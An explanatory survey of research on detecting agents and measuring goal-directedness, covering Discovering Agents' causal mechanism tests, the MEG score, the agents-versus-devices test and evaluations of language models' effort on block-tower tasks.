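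An experimenter who knows how accurate the forecast is can catch the error, because a robot with fixed tastes should switch at 12 after a rain forecast. But a robot with fixed tastes would also switch at 24 if it overrated rain forecasts, treating their likelihood ratio as 8 when it is really 4. As with the drone's warning lights, a second choice can distinguish this robot from one that only cares more about its load. For example, when deciding whether to avoid a road that tends to flood, the robot that overrates the forecast should be too cautious, while the other should not.

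## Agents defined by how they respond to changed mechanisms

A weather forecast changes what a robot expects, but it doesn't change what the robot's actions do. An experimenter could change that by swapping the robot's waterproof cover for one that lets water in. A robot that covers its load to keep it dry would stop once it found out, while a robot that covers it out of habit would carry on. Based on this contrast, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world.

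The definition develops Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, and it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. An observer who saw only the results could call both the firm's price and the rock's size optimal. To tell the firm from the rock, the observer has to change the customers' price sensitivity and the pipe's width, or predict what would happen if they changed.

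### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

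An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The graph would look the same for a clockwork toy that always rolls to the right, so it doesn't show that the mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there.

Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mouse's decision rule governs its choice, the iciness of the floor governs how the mouse's position depends on that choice, and the placement of the cheese governs how getting the cheese depends on the mouse's position. Each mechanism variable has an arrow to the ordinary variable it governs.

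The mechanism variables can also have arrows between them. Many causal models rule this out by assuming that mechanisms are independent. The physical law that relates altitude to temperature, for instance, stays the same whatever the altitudes in a particular country. But a decision rule does depend on other mechanisms. With the original numbers, going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability

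0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. Changing the ice or the cheese changes which choice is better:

| Chance of ending up where it meant to go | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
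| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Changing either mechanism alone reverses the mouse's choice, so the graph gets arrows from both the ice and the cheese placement to the decision rule. The result is a mechanised causal graph. The new arrows run in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, and the placement of the cheese affects how the mouse chooses.

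The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change, so the experimenter has to run many trials. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes it in every trial and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. To intervene on an ordinary variable, the experimenter changes it in a single later trial, for example by lifting the mouse into the left-hand square, so the mouse has no chance to adapt.

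*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced the distinction between interventions made before agents choose their policies and those made afterwards. With several agents, some may know about a change that others don't, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to these cases.

### How the algorithm finds the arrows

The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which variables are decisions. The first of the paper's algorithms needs only a list of ordinary and mechanism variables and a way to set and measure each one. It works as follows:

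1. Choose two variables, one as a possible cause and the other as a possible effect.
2. Fix all the other variables.
3. Set the possible cause to one value, then to another, and compare how the possible effect is distributed in the two cases.
4. If the distributions differ, draw an arrow from the cause to the effect. If they don't, try other values, and draw no arrow if none of them makes a difference.
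5. Repeat this for every pair of variables, in both directions.

The mouse example has six variables, so it needs 30 tests. To test for an arrow from the cheese placement to the decision rule, the experimenter keeps the ice as it is and changes the cheese placement from mostly right to mostly left. The mouse starts choosing left, so the graph gets this arrow. To test for the reverse arrow, the experimenter makes the mouse choose left in every trial and checks whether the cheese placement changes. It doesn't, so there is no reverse arrow. If the cheese were placed by a person trying to outwit the mouse, the placement would change, and the graph would have arrows in both directions.

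In the comments on his forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton estimated that the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables does grow this way, but the algorithm can take much longer because, to rule out an arrow, it has to try every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Kenton suggested merging variables when the algorithm would take too long, and the paper mentions faster methods that need extra assumptions.

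### The cut test

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese placement, but the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. The algorithm detects this by cutting a variable off from its effects and checking whether the decision rule still responds.

Suppose the experimenter starts giving the mouse cheese in half of the trials, wherever it ends up, and the mouse learns this. Its direction no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Its position was therefore only an instrumental goal. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut, so the decision rule's response to the cheese placement counts as having survived.

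After the same cut, a mouse that likes being in the right-hand square, with or without cheese, would still choose right on the original floor and left on a floor where it usually slips. Because its choice still depends on the ice, the algorithm classifies the mouse's position as something it values for its own sake.

The algorithm makes a second cut between the mouse's choice and its effects. The experimenter could install a conveyor belt that carries the mouse left or right at random. If the mouse chooses for the sake of the cheese, it will stop responding to where the cheese is placed, because its choice no longer makes a difference.

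The second cut excludes mechanisms that respond for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a user model predicts. If developers fit the model to past user data, a change in how users react to recommendations will change the model. But the model would change even if its predictions had no effect on anything, so its output isn't a decision. The recommender does make decisions, and because its policy depends on the model, it adapts to how its recommendations influence people, even though it had no incentive to influence them according to an earlier analysis of the ordinary graph.

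An arrow that passes both tests is a terminal edge. If a terminal edge runs from the mechanism of variable X to the mechanism of variable Y, a second algorithm labels X a utility and Y a decision. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, and treats all other variables as chance variables.

The cut test checks whether a drone wants a charged battery for its own sake. An experimenter could power the drone by cable on every flight, so that its battery no longer mattered, and let the drone learn this. The experimenter would then change which of two charging stations works. If the drone still sought out the working station, it would want charge for its own sake, or for a reason that the graph leaves out.

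### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision that affects one of its utilities. All of an agent's decisions and utilities are connected in this way, and none of them is connected to another agent's.
- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets. This requires them to know about the changes.
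- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption fails in some important cases. If a robot and a human share a utility, as in some proposals for AI assistants, the algorithm merges them into a single agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy. Detecting decisions without a guarantee against false positives requires weaker assumptions. The graph has to include something the agent cares about or uses to get what it cares about, and the experimenter has to be able to change that thing in a way that the agent can respond to and that alters its best policy.

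Separating beliefs from goals depends mostly on the second assumption. It specifies the planner and requires the agent's beliefs about the mechanisms to be accurate enough for the agent to choose the best policy. Without it, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns. A full record of what the mouse does for every setting of the ice and the cheese is itself a policy, with the settings as inputs. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose the option it liked least would produce the same record as the mouse that likes cheese. So would a toy built to give those four responses. The experiments rule out a simple habit, such as always going right, but not one elaborate enough to produce all four responses.

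### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen policies

By this definition, the rewired thermostat described earlier is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the rewiring. But if its designers had known that it would control an air conditioner, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

Ryan Carey, who has worked on related causal models, asked in the discussion of *Discovering Agents* whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He gave the same answer about an ant that fights to protect its queen, and suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves. Humans would qualify, because they can adapt to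 a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably wouldn't.

The answer therefore depends on how much of a system's history we include, which is reasonable as long as we keep track of which question we are asking. We should include the designers when explaining why thermostats switch heaters on in the cold, but leave them out when predicting what a thermostat will do after someone rewires it.

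The same distinction applies to AI systems that learn by reinforcement, where a training process adjusts a network to earn more reward. Developers often freeze the network when training ends. The frozen network can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so Kenton and colleagues say that in general it isn't an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would have trained the network to act differently in a different environment.

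Suppose developers train a network to control the mouse while the cheese is mostly on the right, and it learns to go right. They then train a second network with the cheese mostly on the left, and it learns to go left. The experiment shows that the training process selects for getting cheese. But the first network may represent nothing about cheese, and it will keep going right if someone moves the cheese after training. Retraining a system in changed environments therefore reveals the goal of its training, which may not be a goal of the deployed system.

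### Models that adapt to what they read

Language models are harder to classify because a deployed model's weights may be frozen, yet it can still read that something has changed and act differently. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and say it can happen at different speeds. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The paper borrows Dennett's four-level scale, on which creatures adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. It places language models at the top because a model can be taught some things in a prompt and has already learned a lot from human writing.

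Whether such a model changes its policy is debatable. I think it is more useful to treat the earlier part of a conversation as the model's experience and ask how that experience changes its decision rule for the rest of the conversation. On this view, a deployed model can be an agent in its own right, at least for changes it can learn about from its context. If a policy is instead a rule that covers every possible input, the model's policy stays the same, and a message about a change is just another input. But we could also describe a person as following one fixed rule that turns a lifetime of experience into actions, and we would still say that people adapt.

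For example, suppose a coding assistant has one command that archives files and another that deletes them. An experimenter swaps what the commands do and lets the assistant see the results of a few calls. If the assistant then switches commands, it was probably choosing them for their effects on the files. To apply the cut test, the experimenter could make clear that the files no longer matter for the task and then swap the commands again. If the assistant still takes care to archive the files, it may value preserving them independently of the task.

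In this experiment, the change to the world affects the assistant only through what it reads, so a false report of a swap would work just as well if the assistant believed it. A causal intervention on a deployed model's environment therefore has the same weaknesses as an informational one. If the model adapts, that is some evidence of what it cares about, but if it doesn't, it may be indifferent to the change, or it may not have believed or understood that anything changed.

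### Choosing the variables

In the *Discovering Agents* thread, Carey mainly objected that someone must divide the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms before the method can be used. In a physical system, no part is labelled as a policy, and it may be unclear which of a policy's causes represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey thought these questions might have no objectively correct answers, and that the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them in practice.

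Everitt agreed that the method depends on the division between ordinary variables and mechanisms, but pointed to an appendix of the paper that derives this division from a repeated game. Suppose a gambler keeps choosing between slot machines. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on the first choice and its payout, and the payout depends on the machines' odds. If we remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph but keep the influence that passed through them, we get a direct arrow from the odds to the later policy. We then merge the odds from all rounds into one variable and the policies into another. The choices and payouts of a single round are the ordinary variables, and the odds and policy that govern them across rounds are the mechanisms.

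This works well when a system plays the same game many times and its policy stops changing. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt helped supervise, develops the idea for learning systems in general. Ånestrand counts a policy as a mechanism only once it has stopped changing, and suggests treating a policy that keeps changing as an ordinary variable. With two learners, this choice can affect how many agents the model contains, because one learner's policy may stop changing only if the modeller treats the other learner as part of its environment.

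Roman Leventov, another commenter in the *Discovering Agents* thread, objected that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, before the next round begins. This is a particular problem for language models, which may change their approach during a conversation. The repeated game gives a clear division only if learning is slow compared with a round, so the modeller still has to choose how long a round lasts.

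Leventov also argued that many mechanisms can't be changed by an experimenter, and wrote that a mechanism we can observe only through the variable it governs is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". The paper itself advises modellers to make sure they know how to measure and intervene on every variable, including the mechanisms. Everitt replied that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and that the definition is valuable mainly because someone could in principle run the experiment, which makes informal arguments more precise.

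That is a good defence of the definition, but not of using the method to discover an unknown goal. When nobody can run the experiment, the modeller has to guess how the system would respond, and the guess will usually rely on an assumption about the system's goal. This objection is weaker for software, because developers can often change a simulated environment easily. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm more cautiously, as one that discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

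The choice of variables also affects which goal the algorithm finds. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint that determines how a thermometer turns out and whether its readings are correct. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility, and if the modeller leaves out the blueprint instead, the thermometer becomes the decision. Similarly, the mouse that seemed to value the right-hand square for its own sake may only like it because it is warm. An experimenter who suspects this can add warmth to the graph and repeat the cut test, but the test can't identify variables that nobody thought to include.

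### What the method reveals about a goal

If its assumptions hold, the method identifies which variable an agent cares about, but not what the agent wants that variable to be. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine two agents that care about the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible. Both would have an arrow from the bicycle mechanism to their decision rule. Jørgensen et al. therefore treat utility as a function of a variable, not as a variable in the graph. Anything counts as a rational agent if its utility function is constant, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

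An experimenter can learn which outcome an agent prefers from its choices. The mouse chooses right when that makes cheese more likely, so if it is rational, it wants cheese. This preference is all there is to learn about its utility function, because the cheese variable has only two values and the scale of utility is arbitrary.

When a variable has more than two values, the agent's utility function also has a shape. Suppose the mouse can get zero, one or two pieces of cheese, with utility scaled so that none is worth 0 and two are worth 1. On a floor without ice, going left always yields one piece, while going right yields two pieces with probability r and otherwise none. The experimenter varies r and lets the mouse learn each new value. If the mouse starts going right when r exceeds 0.5, it values the second piece as much as the first. If it starts only when r exceeds 0.8, one piece is worth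 0.8 to it, so the second adds only 0.2. Both mice have the same graph, but the interventions used to draw it can also reveal the shape if the experimenter records the value of r at which each mouse switches. Theorems about recovering a reward function give the conditions under which this can work more generally.

Mechanism interventions can also distinguish the two delivery robots that responded identically to every forecast. Robot A cares three times as much about a soaked load as about a delay, while robot B cares equally about both. Suppose an experimenter puts them in a simulator where it rains on 40% of days, gives them no forecasts, and waits until both have learned how often it rains. Robot A weighs rain at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and dry weather at 0.6, so it covers its load. Robot B weighs them at 0.4 and 0.6, so it leaves its load uncovered.

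This works because learning has given the robots the same belief, so only their stakes can explain the difference. Their beliefs must still be calibrated, but the experimenter can now help calibrate them by giving the robots time in the simulator. If robot B still believed the probability of rain was 0.75, it would cover its load too, and the experimenter would overestimate how strongly it prefers to keep the load dry. The experimenter must also assume that the time in the simulator changed the robots' beliefs and not their goals, which is doubtful if the learning consists of retraining a network.

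The goal the method finds can also depend on how finely the modeller divides the system. In actor-critic learning, a common design for AI systems, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks actions with high predictions. In a detailed graph of this design, Kenton and colleagues find two agents. The actor's goal is to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. If the environment changes while the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor doesn't respond.

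Neither the actor nor the critic values reward itself, but the whole program seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a simpler graph, with a single agent that seeks reward, describes the program equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues have now proved this for a one-step version. Every mechanism setting in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and corresponding settings produce the same actions and rewards. Someone who wants to predict the program's effects on the world should therefore look for the goal of the whole program, because the separate goals of the actor and the critic don't show that it is trying to influence its environment.

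## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The cut test gives yes-or-no answers, so it can't describe a mouse that goes for the cheese most of the time. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead propose a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like Dennett, they treat a goal as something an observer attributes to a system to predict what it will do. A candidate goal scores well if assuming it lets the observer predict the system much better than random guessing would.

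MEG also avoids the dispute about which variables count as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller draws the mechanisms as separate variables, whereas MEG gives the mouse the same score either way.

### Scoring a candidate goal

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system could pursue it well or badly. MEG therefore allows for every level of competence:

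1. Choose a candidate utility function U, and list every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it. The measure of randomness is entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely.
3. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts the system. The measure of prediction is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the system actually did.
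4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability.

As a formula,

MEG(U) = max over π* of the average of Σ [log π*(d | s) − log(1/n)]

π* ranges over the policies from step 2, d is the option the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over its actual behaviour.

Step 2 uses the most random policy so that the observer assumes nothing about the system except how well it does on U. For a single decision, that policy is the noisily rational chooser described earlier, which picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how rational the chooser is. When β is zero, the chooser picks at random, and as β grows, it makes fewer mistakes. For a series of decisions, an algorithm adjusts β until the model policy has the same expected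 utility as the system.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, each of which is equally likely, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random way to get the cheese with probability q is to go towards it with probability q, whichever side it is on. That policy predicts the mouse with an average log probability of

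0.8 × log q + 0.2 × log(1 − q)

The prediction's average log probability is −0.69 when q is 0.5, −0.54 when q is 0.9, and highest at −0.50 when q is 0.8. The uniform guess also scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so its log probability is 0 and MEG is 0.69.

The score measures how strongly the evidence favours a goal hypothesis over random choice. Over 20 trials, a score of 0.19 per trial typically makes the mouse's choices about 47 times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under random choice. For the perfect mouse, the factor is about a million. Each decision can add at most log n to the score, so a system that makes many decisions can score far above the perfect mouse's 0.69.

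An observer with no particular goal in mind can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score. If the only outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three kinds of utility function to try: those that assign more utility to getting the cheese, more to missing it, or the same to both.

### Differences the score ignores

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling or shifting a utility function doesn't change its MEG. Simpler methods don't guarantee this. For example, with β fixed at 1, the formula for noisy choice gives the perfect mouse's behaviour a log probability of −0.13. Doubling the utility raises this to −0.018, even though the doubled utility represents the same preferences. MEG tries every β, so when the utility doubles, halving β gives the same prediction.

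The same freedom means that MEG cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also mention that a simple fix is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice.

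The fix works only if the system understands its situation. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but confuses left and right, so it always runs the wrong way. Its signed score for getting cheese would be −0.69, and an observer would conclude that the mouse hates cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner produces the same behaviour from the same goal.

MEG also makes the broader assumption that the system knows the real chances of each outcome, because it uses those chances to calculate expected utility. For example, in a place where it rains half the time, delivery robot A is right about the weather and robot B is wrong, but their different stakes offset this, so they cover their loads on the same days. Every candidate goal therefore gets the same score for both robots, and MEG can't distinguish an unusual goal from a mistaken belief.

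Two other results limit which goals an observer can attribute to a system. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, so an observer can't attribute a goal about the weather to a robot, however closely its behaviour tracks the forecast. Any system that doesn't act randomly gets the maximum score if its own actions count as outcomes and the class of utility functions is flexible enough. Its goal can then be defined as doing exactly what it does, and MEG excludes this goal only if the observer doesn't count actions as outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. An observer would have to score it on the text's effects, such as whether a program runs or a user changes her mind.

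### Means that score as high as ends

Leaving out actions doesn't exclude every instrumental goal. Suppose a system's decision affects a final outcome T only through an intermediate outcome S, so that anyone who knows S learns nothing more about T from the decision. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system then scores at least as high for S as for T. They call S a pseudo-terminal goal.

The proof starts with any utility function over T and gives each value of S the expected utility that follows from it:

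U(S = s) = the sum, over all t, of P(T = t | S = s) × U(T = t)

Every policy earns the same expected utility on the new function as on the old one, so the most random policies for the old function are also the most random for the new one. The score for S comes from the best predictor in a set that includes all the predictors for T, so it can't be lower than the score for T.

The earlier mouse on the icy floor fits this description. It couldn't see the cheese, which was in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. If getting cheese is worth 1, the formula makes the right-hand square worth 0.9 and the left-hand square worth 0.1. A mouse that always chooses right scores 0.69 both for the goal of getting cheese and for the goal of being on the right.

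The cut test can distinguish the two. An observer could get a similar result from MEG by giving the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, letting it learn this, and scoring its choices on both the ordinary floor and a floor where it usually slips the wrong way. A mouse that wanted the right-hand square itself would still score 0.69 for that goal, while a mouse that wanted only cheese would score zero. The second mouse would end up on the right in only half of trials, whether it chose at random or kept going right out of habit.

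The theorem doesn't apply to the mouse that can see the cheese. That mouse wants to be on the left in some trials and on the right in others, so its position alone doesn't determine whether it gets the cheese. It goes right half the time, and its score for being on the right is zero. A means can be mistaken for an end only when the system wants it to take the same value in every situation.

The theorem helps anyone who wants to detect goals early. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system directed at an outcome next week must also be directed at outcomes tomorrow, so an observer needn't wait to see how a long plan turns out. But the observer can't tell from tomorrow's results what the plan is for.

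### A narrower goal in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward of 10 for being in a goal square at the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the start and the goal. Each cliff square gives a reward of −10, and every other square gives −1. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent an extra square up, so an agent taking the shortest route may be blown onto the cliff.

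In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four along the top row and the back column, and computed the best policy for each version. They then scored each policy twice, once against the reward it was built to maximise and once against the best utility function that a small neural network could find:

| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found for any utility |
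|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

In the first row, the actual reward scores higher than the supposed best utility function because the network's search can miss the best one, so the second column is a lower bound. In the other rows, the actual reward scores far lower than the utility function the network found. This is because the best policy for a four-square region always heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the rest, as a map of where the policies spend their time shows. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behaviour more sharply, since fewer policies do well on it.

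The observer thus attributes to the agent a narrower goal than the one it was built to pursue. This does no harm on the ordinary grid, because both goals lead to the same route. If someone walled off the nearest squares, a replanning agent pursuing the actual reward would go to one of the others, but one pursuing the narrower goal would have no reason to.

The other experiment added noise to the agent's choices, so that it usually took the best action but sometimes picked another. Its MEG fell towards zero as the noise increased, as it should. But even at the lowest noise level, 0.1, the actual reward scored only 2.4, while the network found a utility function that scored 26.1. The likely reason is that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones under MEG's assumed planner, but this agent made mistakes next to the cliff as often as anywhere else. If so, the network's utility function scored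 higher because it compensated for the wrong planner.

### When the trials favour the wrong goal

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ, because those moves lead to different parts of the environment. A goal can also score well just because it matches the real one in the trials the observer happened to run.

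Suppose a mouse wants only cheese, which is on the right in 90% of trials. The mouse always finds cheese that is on the right, but it smells cheese that is on the left only 40% of the time. When it smells nothing, it goes right, where the cheese usually is. It therefore goes right in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% of trials and gets the cheese in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 94%. An observer who assumes that the mouse always knows where the cheese is will calculate a higher MEG for being on the right (0.53) than for getting cheese (0.47), even though the mouse wants only cheese.

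The observer could correct this by finding out what the mouse can smell. The mouse always makes the best choice for getting cheese given what it knows, so a model that included the scent would give cheese the full 0.69. When the observer can't find out what a system knows, changing the environment may work instead. Suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials, and the mouse learns this and starts going left when it smells nothing. If its nose is now as poor on the right as it was on the left, it gets the cheese in 94% of trials and goes right in only 4%. Across equal numbers of trials from both arrangements, the mouse goes right half the time, so its score for being on the right drops to zero, while its score for cheese stays at 0.47.

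MacDermott and colleagues suggest interventions of this kind for future work. They expect true goals to keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, and spurious ones to stop doing so. They also say that computing MEG already requires some access to the environment as well as a record of the system's behaviour, because the observer has to run many different policies there to learn what each would achieve.

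### Agent or device

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, which is a weak competitor. A clockwork toy that runs in circles is easy to predict, but not because it wants anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with simple mechanical rules instead. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises something. Starting with equal odds, they apply Bayes' rule:

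P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covers four possible goals, one per balloon, and allows for occasional mistakes. The device hypothesis covers every rule that picks the next move from the last move and the kind of square in front, of which there are about 10¹⁴ even without randomness. In the results, a lower number means that the hypothesis made the path more likely:

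| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably device |

The numbers are negative logarithms of probabilities. For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means the path is about 940 times as likely under the agent hypothesis. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon is so hard to reach that a device would rarely get there. An observer can predict the wall-follower using only the rule "turn when there is a wall in front", even though it looks as though it wants to avoid walls.

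Whether an observer classifies a system as an agent or a device depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues scored a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, with lower scores being better. When they considered only agents that never change their goal, the agent score was 92.1 and the device score was 64.5, so an observer would classify the system as a device. When they allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the observer would classify it as an agent.

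The test also classifies frozen networks differently from Kenton and colleagues' definition. The go program AlphaGo included a network that chose moves from the board position without searching ahead. Under their definition, a frozen network like this generally isn't an agent. But Orseau and colleagues note that describing it as a device would take a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its behaviour well. Their test is therefore more useful for predicting how the network plays ordinary games, and Kenton and colleagues' definition is more useful for predicting what it would do if someone changed the rules.

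### Effort and ability in language models

A language model may perform poorly because it lacks the ability to achieve a goal, rather than because it isn't pursuing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic problem for behavioural tests. MEG doesn't distinguish between the two causes, so a model that pursues a goal but fails to achieve it gets a low score.

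Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure instead how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices average 15 cm, the model could average 18 cm using its full ability, and it actually averages 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds as well as it can.

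To estimate full ability, the researchers break a task into parts and test the model on each part separately. In the tower task, the model doesn't know how tall the blocks are. It can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average result over 10,000 simulations is their estimate of the model's full ability.

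There were three other tasks. In one, the model received the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last combined the whole process, from measuring the blocks to building the towers. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times per task with each of three, four and five blocks.

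No model clearly scored 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the gap could be chance. The main problem was that models put too little effort into gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, said it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so, and its towers came out uneven.

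Long conversations alone don't explain the shortfall. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they handled the whole task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its full ability.

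The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable trait of each model. But all eight models are now old, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the method still applies.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, rather than discovering what its goals are. They note that training may have given it others, such as keeping answers short. A model that stops measuring early may care little about the tower, or it may care about finishing quickly. An experimenter could try to tell these apart by making extra measurements take no extra effort, for example by letting a single command return 20 readings. A model that was only in a hurry should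 then build better towers, while one that was indifferent to the tower might still ignore the readings.

### Goals in the eye of the beholder

All these scores depend on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a system fits a particular modelling framework, and another framework could give a different but equally valid answer.

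In one of the paper's examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG for cheese is zero, the same as for a mouse wandering about. In another example, two mice compete for the cheese, and each has to predict what the other will do. Each mouse's decision therefore depends on the other's, and the causal graphs behind MEG don't allow such cycles. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

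Their more general objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An observer can always add another condition to the description, and the mouse's behaviour so far may not favour one version over another.

They also tested whether goals can be read from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence that many different sets of weights can serve the same purpose. It isn't evidence that there is no fact about which task a network learned, since someone who ran the networks on examples from both tasks could probably have told them apart.

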